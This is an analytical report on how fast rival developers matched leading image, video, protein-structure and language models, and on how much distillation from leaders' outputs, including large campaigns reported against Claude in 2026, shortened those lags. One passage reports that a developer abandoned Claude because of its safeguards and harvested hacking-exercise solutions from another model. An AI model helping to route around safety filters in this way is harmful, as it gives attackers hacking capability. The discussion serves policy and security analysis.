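On 6 April 2022, OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into realistic pictures. It used diffusion, as most image models have since. In training, the network learns to remove random noise from pictures. Afterwards it can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears. OpenAI described its method the same month in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). In the notation of *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, it comes down to

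p(x | y) = p(x | z, y) · p(z | y)

Here y is the caption, x the picture and z a short numerical summary of the picture. The summary comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. One part of DALL-E 2 predicts z from the caption, and another generates the picture from z and the caption.

Before DALL-E 2 came out, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (December 2021) had already shown rivals how to use far less computing power by running diffusion on a compressed version of the picture instead of on every pixel. The code was public. Stable Diffusion, a larger open-weight model of this kind, came out on 22 August 2022, eight months after the method and four and a half months after DALL-E 2.

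A lack of training data could have slowed rivals. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022) notes that OpenAI never publicly released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the first CLIP. But in March 2022 the German non-profit LAION published more than five billion such pairs from the web, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained on part of that collection.

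Google presented Imagen on 23 May, seven weeks after DALL-E 2. *Image Generation Models* describes it as simpler in design, with a very large language model to read the caption. On the usual automatic test, which compares generated pictures with real photographs, Imagen scored 7.3 to DALL-E 2's 10.4 (lower is better). Google was almost certainly well into the project before OpenAI's announcement, so the seven weeks measure how close the two companies already were. Google didn't let the public use Imagen at the time. Midjourney, a small American company, opened its image service to everyone in July, but no comparable test shows when it caught up.

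A second jump came on 25 March 2025, when OpenAI let GPT-4o generate images itself instead of passing requests to a separate image model. This made it much better at putting legible text into images and at editing images on request. Google had offered the same kind of built-in image generation two weeks earlier, with weaker results.

| Leader | Closed follower | Open-weight follower | Basis for the match |
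|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, 6 April 2022 | Imagen, 23 May 2022 (1.5 months); Midjourney, 12 July 2022 (3.2 months) | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 (4.5 months) | Automatic score for Imagen, users' opinions for the others |
| GPT-4o images, 25 March 2025 | ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, April 2025 (about a month) | Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, September 2025 (about six months) | Votes between pairs of pictures |

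Votes favor pictures that look good. They are a weaker measure of whether a model can correct a diagram repeatedly without spoiling its earlier corrections, which was part of what made GPT-4o useful.

### Video: rivals on sale before the leader

OpenAI published its first clips from Sora, a video model, on 15 February 2024. They ran for up to a minute and looked far better than anything rivals offered. In an accompanying report, OpenAI explained that Sora combined diffusion with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but left out the model's size and training data.

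The Chinese company Kuaishou launched Kling on 6 June, and the American companies Luma and Runway released their own models the same month. OpenAI didn't put Sora on sale until 9 December, when it released a faster version called Sora Turbo. Six days earlier, the Chinese company Tencent had published the weights of HunyuanVideo.

| Leader | Closed follower | Open-weight follower | Basis for the match |
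|---|---|---|---|
| Sora preview, 15 February 2024 | Kling, 6 June 2024 (3.7 months) | HunyuanVideo, 3 December 2024 (9.6 months); Alibaba's Wan 2.1, 25 February 2025 (12.4 months) | Demonstration clips for Kling, Tencent's own human ratings against other rivals, automatic tests for Wan |
| Google's Veo 3, 20 May 2025 | OpenAI's Sora 2, 30 September 2025 (4.4 months) | Ovi, October 2025 (about 4.5 months) | Picture and matching sound from one model |

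Nobody can say exactly when a rival matched the Sora of February 2024, because outsiders had only clips that OpenAI had chosen. Kling's 3.7 months is therefore the time until a company offered something similar. Customers could use Kling six months before they could use Sora. A thief who copied Sora in February would have been less than four months ahead of Kling's users, provided that Kling was really as good.

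Veo 3's advance was speech and sound effects that fit the picture, and the second row shows only when an open model offered that feature. Ovi made five-second clips and was clearly weaker than Veo 3, so users who wanted Veo 3's quality from an open model had to wait longer than the table suggests.

Video models also took larger teams. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) names about 80 contributors, whereas the paper on Boltz-1, an open-weight protein model from autumn 2024, has 13 authors.

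### AlphaFold 2: most of the way in seven months

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet made public. Google's DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its median error was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method.

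DeepMind presented these results at the end of November 2020 but did not publish its method until 15 July 2021. In the meantime rivals had little more than a conference talk. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list the five ideas it contained:

- start from the raw sequences of related proteins, lined up with each other;
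- use attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of the chain;
- pass information back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances within the protein;
- refine the positions of the atoms directly;
- train the whole network in one piece, from sequence to final shape.

Baek's group, at the University of Washington, tried many ways of combining these ideas. It first built a network with two tracks, one for sequences and one for distances, then added a third for positions in space to create RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold joined CAMEO, a continuous blind test, on 15 May 2021, and over the next five weeks it beat the other servers on 69 medium and hard proteins. The group published its paper on the same day as DeepMind.

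RoseTTAFold did not match AlphaFold 2, though. Ho, at Epoch AI, estimated from a chart in the paper that RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 per cent on the CASP proteins and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2, on a scale where 100 means the predicted shape is exactly right. RoseTTAFold was about twice as far from a perfect score. The comparison may overstate RoseTTAFold's performance, because DeepMind made its predictions before the answers were public and Baek's group made its own afterwards.

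Baek and colleagues suggest three reasons for the shortfall: too little computer memory for larger models, differences in design, and DeepMind's use of more computing power per prediction. The extra computing power probably mattered little, since Jumper and colleagues later found that AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate, and eight times as fast, without the repeated runs they had used in the contest. Memory is a more likely reason, since it also limited how many related sequences RoseTTAFold could use. Missing details may have mattered just as much. According to Ho, rivals learned the exact architecture and the training innovations only from DeepMind's paper. For example, DeepMind had used a first version of the model to predict some 350,000 structures and then trained the final version partly on the most reliable predictions, which made it considerably more accurate.

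It is less clear whether RoseTTAFold took less compute to train than AlphaFold 2. Ho estimates 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for RoseTTAFold, which trained on 64 Nvidia V100 chips for four weeks, and 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. The RoseTTAFold estimate fits the V100's ordinary speed for 16-bit numbers. But the chip also has matrix units that are about four times as fast, and if Baek's group used those as efficiently, RoseTTAFold took more compute than AlphaFold 2.

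Baek's group, which took seven months, was an unusually strong rival, having come second in the same contest. But its model, RoseTTAFold, was useful well before it was as good as DeepMind's. Its predictions helped researchers work out four crystal structures that they had failed to solve with earlier models, so it was an adequate substitute for that purpose even though it scored ten points lower.

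### The slow copy of a free model

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and weights with the paper, so most biologists no longer needed a rival model. DeepMind held back the training code and the prepared training data, as *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* notes. Outsiders could therefore run the model but not easily retrain it. OpenFold, a copy that anyone can train, followed in June 2022.

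On 90 protein parts from the 2022 contest, OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, according to *OpenProteinSet*. Each score is uncertain by about five points either way, so the two models performed about equally well. But OpenFold's training data included structures published up to December 2021, more than three years past AlphaFold 2's cutoff. Its developers also used AlphaFold 2's own weights to predict the extra structures for training, because starting from scratch would have cost too much.

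A copy made from a full description took 11 months, which seems odd given that RoseTTAFold needed only seven after a talk. Preparation explains part of the difference, since *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* puts the work of aligning the sequences at millions of processor hours. I suspect it mattered more that the copy's developers had less motive to hurry, because DeepMind was giving the original away.

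A thief's gain shrinks in the same way. Someone who copied AlphaFold 2 when the contest ended in July 2020 would have had it for a year before DeepMind released it publicly.

### AlphaFold 3: four months with the pseudocode

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* on 8 May 2024. They tested it on PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins that each have a small molecule attached. A prediction succeeds if it puts the small molecule within 2 ångström of its measured position. AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 76 per cent of cases, by a rival's count. RoseTTAFold All-Atom, an earlier general model, succeeded in 42 per cent, according to *Beyond rigid docking*.

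This time DeepMind offered the model only through its own server, and only for non-commercial use. But according to Abramson and colleagues' *Addendum* (2024), the paper's supplement contained extensive pseudocode, a step-by-step description that a programmer can turn into working code. DeepMind did not release the code for running the model until November.

By then the start-up Chai Discovery had already released the first rival model, Chai-1. The company's own figure for its success rate on PoseBusters is 77 per cent. The one-point gap with DeepMind's model is about four proteins out of 428, so the two were level on this test. The forum user boboviz reposted the announcement of Chai-1 on 10 September, so it was public within about four months of DeepMind's paper.

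A group at MIT followed in November with Boltz-1. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) say they began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its supplement, then changed what they thought they could improve, including the order of the calculations in two parts of the network. They trained for 68,000 steps on batches of 128 examples, compared with nearly 150,000 steps on batches of 256 for AlphaFold 3, and estimate that DeepMind used roughly four times as much computing time.

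| Leader | Follower | Lag | Test | Follower's result | Leader's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7 months | CASP 2020 proteins | 80.3 | 90.2 |
| AlphaFold 2, published July 2021 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 11 months | CASP 2022 proteins | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months | PoseBusters | 77% | 76% |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 months | 541 recent structures | Level where proteins meet other molecules | Slightly better overall |

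All four followers published weights, though Chai Discovery allowed only non-commercial use of its files.

The early evidence that Boltz-1 had caught up with AlphaFold 3 was thin. On its launch page, *boltz 1*, the MIT Jameel Clinic argued that the model matched Chai-1 "and, therefore, AlphaFold3". The page also gave Boltz-1 a score of 65 per cent for placing small molecules, against 40 per cent for Chai-1. When Wohlwend and colleagues later ran all three models side by side, the differences at such contact points were within the margin of error. AlphaFold 3 kept a slight lead on average accuracy, probably because it handled DNA and RNA better. All three often produced physically impossible details, such as overlapping atoms. An updated version, Boltz-1x, passed the physical checks in 97 per cent of cases, against about 58 per cent for AlphaFold 3, so Boltz had overtaken AlphaFold 3 on that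 measure within a year.

Other models soon followed AlphaFold 3. *AI-enabled protein design facilitates future plant research and crop breeding* lists Chai-1, Boltz-1, Baidu's HelixFold3 and ByteDance's Protenix as tools that replicate most of what AlphaFold 3 does.

Antibodies are the main exception. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites FoldBench, a shared test on which AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody binds to its target in 47.9 per cent of cases, well ahead of the other models. Reviews from 2026 disagree about whether Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, has closed the gap. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* says Boltz-2 beats AlphaFold 3, especially on antibodies, while *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places it slightly below. The first review also says that Chai-1's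 training code is freely available, which Wohlwend and colleagues contradict, so its comparison deserves some caution. If the second review is right, open models still trailed AlphaFold 3 slightly after two years, although they had matched it on small molecules within four to six months.

*AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found AlphaFold 3 only slightly better than methods based on AlphaFold 2 at predicting complexes made only of proteins. The difference disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold 2 generate a very large number of candidate structures, which took more computing time but didn't require a new model.

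### What made the fields differ

| Follower | Training | Data | What the leader had published | How people score the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | About 150,000 chip-hours | Public | A paper on its method | Preferences, rough automatic scores |
| HunyuanVideo | Not published | Developer's own | An outline | Preferences |
| RoseTTAFold | About 43,000 chip-hours | Public | Five ideas in a talk | Measured structures |
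| Boltz-1 | A quarter of AlphaFold 3's computing time | Public | Pseudocode | Measured structures |
| Llama 3.1 405B (against GPT-4) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer's own | Test results, no design | Benchmarks |
| DeepSeek R1 (against o1-preview) | 147,000 chip-hours on top of V3 | Developer's own | Test results and an outline | Problems with checkable answers |

The chips differ between rows, but GPT-4 took about 7,000 times as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. A university group could afford to try several designs for a protein model, but few companies had the money for even one attempt at GPT-4.

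Protein researchers also share their most important data. Boltz-1 and AlphaFold 3 both learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, with the same cut-off date of 30 September 2021. The large sequence collection DeepMind used for AlphaFold 2 was also public, and other teams in the contest used it. Language model developers can start from public web pages, but they select and clean them privately and often pay for more data that nobody else sees.

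Working from five ideas behind AlphaFold 2, a strong group got most of the way to matching it in seven months. A start-up that had pseudocode for AlphaFold 3 matched that model on one test in four months. The pseudocode surely helped, but two cases are too few to tell how much of the three-month difference it explains, and the followers of AlphaFold 3 had other advantages. They could study AlphaFold 2's code, and OpenFold had shown how to train such a network. Boltz-1 also learned from about 270,000 predicted structures from the OpenFold project. That project had made its own set of that size with AlphaFold 2's weights. DeepMind's earlier openness therefore probably shortened the lead of its later, more closed model.

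Catching up is easier in protein structure than in images because a follower can check each new idea against measured structures within hours, while an image developer needs many human judgements to notice a small improvement. But the scores from these checks have limits. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* describes experiments in which researchers altered the site where a small molecule attaches, and AlphaFold 3 still tended to put the molecule there, apparently because it had partly memorised familiar combinations. A follower trained on the same archive could match AlphaFold 3's score by memorising the same combinations. Morehead and Cheng (2024) also found that, for new or unusual proteins, a model that predicts the overall structure well may still get the interactions wrong.

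### Which lags carry over to language models

AlphaFold 3 is the closest parallel to o1. In both cases a follower could try the new method cheaply and check the answers automatically. The lags were almost the same, at 4.1 months for Chai-1 and 4.3 for R1. R1 managed this even though OpenAI published no pseudocode, so a follower with a strong base model apparently doesn't need it. Four months is a reasonable first guess for how long rivals will take to catch up with the next new training method of this kind, but a poor one for a model whose advantage comes from a training run that few rivals can afford.

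Stable Diffusion came out four and a half months after DALL-E 2, but that gap is a less reliable guide to other cases because its developers already had a working method when DALL-E 2 appeared. Imagen's seven-week gap is more relevant to rival frontier laboratories, which also tend to have similar projects under way. Stealing a model might save such a laboratory only weeks.

Any developer that announces a model long before selling it, as OpenAI did with Sora and o3, shows rivals what to aim for while customers still have nothing to use.

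AlphaFold 3 also shows how much the lag depends on what users are allowed to do with a model. A university biologist could use DeepMind's server from the first day and would have gained little from a stolen copy beyond the freedom to alter it. A drug company was not allowed to use the server commercially, so it had to wait four months for Chai-1's website, which allowed commercial work, or six months for Boltz-1, which it could run on its own machines without sharing its unpublished molecules.

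## How much of the catch-up comes from training on a leader's outputs?

Training on a leader's outputs (distillation) probably shortens a developer's lag by a few months, though nobody has measured exactly how much. Distillation works very well in narrow subjects such as competition mathematics, and Anthropic alone says that Chinese rivals had well over 100 million exchanges with its Claude models in 2026. But a follower still needs a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning, and the lag was already about half a year before anyone reported copying on that scale.

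### Probabilities, answers and grades

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Distillation in the strict sense, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named in 2015, trains a "student" model to reproduce all the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". Training minimises the loss

L_strict = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | text before t) · ln q(v | text before t)

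where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, t runs over the positions in the text and v over the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "because" 60 per cent, "since" 30 and "as" 10, while the student gives them 50, 30 and 20. The loss at that position is 0.94. Its lowest possible value is 0.90, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's.

In the loose sense, now the common one, the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote:

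L_loose = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | text before t)

Here yₜ is the token the teacher produced. If that token was "because", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the student gets no information about the other two words. Over many samples the loss again averages 0.94, so written answers carry the same information as the probabilities, but with far more noise. Estimating the teacher's 60 per cent probability to within two points would take about 600 samples at that one position.

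Companies that sell access to closed models return text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so rivals normally have to distil in the loose sense. A thief with the weights could compute the probability of every possible token, on as many questions as their hardware allowed.

A rival can also use the leader's model as a grader. The rival's model writes answers, the leader's model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. scaling01 thinks this can already count as distillation. This kind of grading helps most where no program can check an answer, as with a research plan. But the rival's model has to produce a good answer by itself before the grader can reward it.

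None of these methods gives the follower the leader's training data or the lessons of its failed experiments.

### Style without ability in 2023

In the best-known early study of loose distillation, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's, but on benchmarks the imitators closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's style, which the raters mistook for ability. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of imitating proprietary ones.

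Followers have since done that, so distillation now starts from much stronger models. They also collect far more data, including worked reasoning as well as finished answers. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to train smaller models on R1's answers, by Epoch AI's count, and MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude. The MiniMax figure assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is Nathan Lambert's guess. He thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

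### R1's answers in smaller models

DeepSeek's own experiment of January 2025 shows how much a student can learn. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the 800,000 samples it had used for R1. Epoch AI lists the results on AIME, on the MATH set of competition problems and on the science test GPQA:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
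| Qwen trained on R1's samples | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| The same | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| The same | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| The same | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so it is much larger than it appears in the table. The 32-billion-parameter model came within 7 points of R1 on AIME with about a twentieth as many parameters.

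The smallest model still solved 84 per cent of the MATH problems, but it did far worse on the two harder tests. On GPQA, it scored only 9 points above chance. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

DeepSeek trained on written samples in these runs, so they are distillation in the loose sense, although Epoch describes them as the strict kind, with access to probabilities. That makes them better evidence about what an outsider could do, but DeepSeek had R1's complete, unfiltered reasoning from the start, which no outsider did.

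DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without R1's samples. According to its preprint, that version scored 47 per cent on AIME, 26 points below the distilled one. For a small model, then, training on a stronger model's outputs worked better than reinforcement learning alone. Distillation still depended on someone training R1 first, and none of the distilled models in the table beat it.

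### How much computing power distillation saves

Epoch AI finds that distillation from R1 reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. A difference that large suggests that results on one test are a poor guide to general ability, so Epoch looked for broader evidence and found two pieces, both weak.

The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch says it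 doesn't know how these savings in tokens and parameters translate into compute. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold shortage of compute without removing it.

The think tank IFP's figures imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a twofold saving in compute is equivalent to roughly 3 months of growth, and a fivefold saving to roughly 7.5 months. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold saving, which agrees with Epoch's guess. Neither IFP's estimate nor Epoch's guess comes from comparing models trained with and without a leader's outputs.

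### What American companies reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It extended the accusation to seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
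|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

The seventh is SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Most of the campaigns targeted reasoning, programming and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and Alibaba used it to help build training environments and study model architectures. Such help with research could speed up a follower even if it never trained on Claude's answers.

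These volumes are large enough to matter. In ten days in June, Z.ai passed 770,609 exchanges through a system that cleaned up Claude's reasoning for training, almost as many as the 800,000 samples DeepSeek had used for its Qwen models. At Lambert's 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's total would be 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But not every exchange becomes a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training.

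In February, Anthropic cited as evidence shared payment methods, technical data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and observations by other companies. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start collecting a new model's outputs almost as soon as the leader releases it.

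OpenAI's accusations involve much smaller numbers. Just Security reports that in February OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways to harvest its models' outputs systematically. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts since early July to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked the core of that campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that it peaked on 24 and 25 July at 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, and that these were "not necessarily successful". Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the peak came too late to help that model.

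Google's threat analysts documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security.

The latest accusation came in October, when The Information cited people with direct knowledge who said that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra (The Indian Express, *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*). OpenAI had begun to release Astra only in early September, so if the report is right, a rival can use a leader's outputs in its own product within two months. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support the accusation.

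Outsiders have little other evidence. Some researchers compare which words and phrases different models overuse. Epoch AI says one such comparison could suggest that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight to give this. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

### Replies and government action

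Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was "too early" to judge whether OpenAI's models had been used. Fortune (2026) compared the February accusations with Anthropic's own copyright dispute, which the company had settled for $1.5 billion. The comparison makes a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't help estimate how much Chinese models gained from Claude.

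Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it sells a competing product and supports American limits on chip exports to China. In February it argued that China's rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and so did not prove that the export limits had failed. Anthropic can use its records to show that rivals sent the requests, but it has published no figure for how much better the resulting models became.

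The US government has largely sided with Anthropic. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Those outputs could have contributed only to a late stage of K3's training, because Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at Anthropic's Opus models and doesn't repeat the claim about Fable.

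On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and export blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu the same month. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, reports that the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique, said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, and promised nothing concrete.

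Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had become ordinary industrial practice. Beijing encourages it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Most of this evidence concerns small models for particular jobs, so it is weak evidence of how fast Moonshot or DeepSeek approach the frontier.

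### Does distillation explain the short lag?

The timing partly fits. scaling01 looked for when Chinese progress sped up and found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since sometime between August and October 2025. The effect remained after correcting for the index's upper limit. But the ECI shows no general catch-up. Z.ai gained 16.2 points a year on it and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic, or 25 with Mythos Preview included. Whatever sped up Chinese models in late 2025 mainly improved their performance on the agent and programming tasks that dominate the Artificial Analysis index.

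The campaigns against Claude targeted those same skills. This overlap is weak support for the argument, because those skills are also the easiest to improve without Claude: a program can check the results, and developers can use public tests as targets. scaling01 considers several other explanations, including that following is easier than leading and that two successful laboratories may have been lucky, and believes the answer is a mixture of all of them.

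A better clue seems to be that Kimi K3 failed to build a complete attack from any of the browser flaws in the British and American assessment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain very few examples of advanced hacking. scaling01 had made the same prediction before the assessment came out, but already knew of weak results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

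However, Anthropic itself found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even when the harvested exchanges "contain little about those subjects", because general reasoning carries over. If so, a model distilled from Claude should not be especially weak at hacking. Anthropic doesn't quantify this transfer, which may be too small to produce a working browser exploit. Still, a developer that trained towards public programming tests without using Claude would probably have K3's weakness too.

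A better test would use tasks that American models answer freely but that no public benchmark covers. Distillation should help a follower with those tasks, but training towards public tests should not. CAISI's private software test comes close to this. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by more there than on the public one. The larger gap is only weak evidence for training towards tests over distillation, because the private test spreads strong models further apart anyway.

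Z.ai's next model is some evidence that distillation helps rivals catch up. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai wrote hacking exercises from public records of software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's best model. It says Z.ai had tried Fable first but gave up because of its safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* relays Anthropic's statement that a US government centre then rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build complete exploits. Distillation aimed at one skill may well have produced that improvement, but the exercises would also have suited reinforcement learning, and nobody outside the company knows how much each contributed. GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind on cyber.

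A comparison of Alibaba and Moonshot suggests that what a laboratory does with a leader's outputs matters more than how many it has. Anthropic counted more than six times as many exchanges from Alibaba as from Moonshot between May and July, yet scaling01 describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a noticeable jump over Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max on the Artificial Analysis index. The comparison is crude, because some data is worth more than other data, some of the exchanges came too late to help either model, and the count covers only what Anthropic detected.

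Much of that work is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites Lambert's argument that a model needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without this step, but tested the model on only a narrow range of tasks. Reinforcement learning also overlaps with training on a leader's outputs, since a follower can use the leader's model to write exercises and grade its own model's attempts.

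Rivals have also caught up quickly where they had no outputs to copy. RoseTTAFold closed most of the gap with AlphaFold 2 in seven months, before DeepMind released anything outsiders could run. DeepSeek matched o1-preview in 4.3 months, although OpenAI hid the model's reasoning. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs.

No published study isolates how much distillation shortens the lag. A developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the leader's outputs, and compare how far each version lags the frontier. On the rough conversion above, Chinese developers who now trail by about six months would trail by 9 to 13 months without any distillation, and stolen weights would be worth correspondingly more to them.

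### The defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the estimate refers to tokens of Claude's reasoning, and that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. If the estimate is right, the coming Chinese releases will be close to an experiment on how much catching up depends on training on a leader's outputs.

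A cut of that size might matter less than it seems. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, almost twice as many samples as DeepSeek used to distil R1's reasoning into Qwen. Distillers can also switch to another developer's models. According to IBTimes UK, sources say that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser.

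Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon after the change to be a fair test. Later models will be hard to interpret because Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the cause could be the chip limits, the loss of Claude's reasoning, or both.

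## How much comes from published ideas and from researchers who change employers?

Published ideas and departing researchers both help rivals catch up, but there is little evidence that either determines how fast they do so. Rivals matched GPT-4 and o1 although OpenAI had not published how it built them, and companies that recruited from the leading laboratories have had mixed results. Releasing a model probably matters more, because it shows other developers that something is possible and suggests where to look for the method. Rivals get all of this legally, so it is part of the baseline for measuring the effect of a theft, but files that an employee copies on the way to a new job are not.

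### What a release gives away

Before a breakthrough, nobody knows whether the project will work. Suppose a new kind of model would cost $50 million to develop and would be worth $200 million. If the chance of success is one in five, the project is worth $40 million on average, so a careful manager turns it down. Then a rival releases such a model. The manager still knows nothing about the method, but the chance of success might now be nine in ten. That makes the project worth $180 million on average, and the manager approves it.

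A release also shortens the search for the method. Suppose researchers have n equally promising approaches, exactly one of them works, and they test them one after another. The number of tests they need is, on average,

(n + 1) ÷ 2

If one of ten approaches works and a follower tests them in random order, it needs an average of 5.5 tests to find the right one. If the follower can tell from the leader's model that seven of the ten can't be right, the average falls to 2. OpenAI's charts for o1 probably helped rivals this way, by letting them drop ideas that involved neither reinforcement learning nor more computing time per question. A follower whose first attempts fail also has a reason to keep trying, because it knows that some approach works. But it still has to run the remaining tests, and each costs as much as it would have cost the leader.

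Once one laboratory has succeeded, others realise they can too and put far more effort into it. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and others broke soon afterwards.

DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Any developer with a good base model could have tried it, yet nobody outside OpenAI released a comparable reasoning model until o1-preview was out. Just over three months after that release, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google all had one. They already had access to an algorithm, but they seem to have lacked a good reason to spend heavily on this approach.

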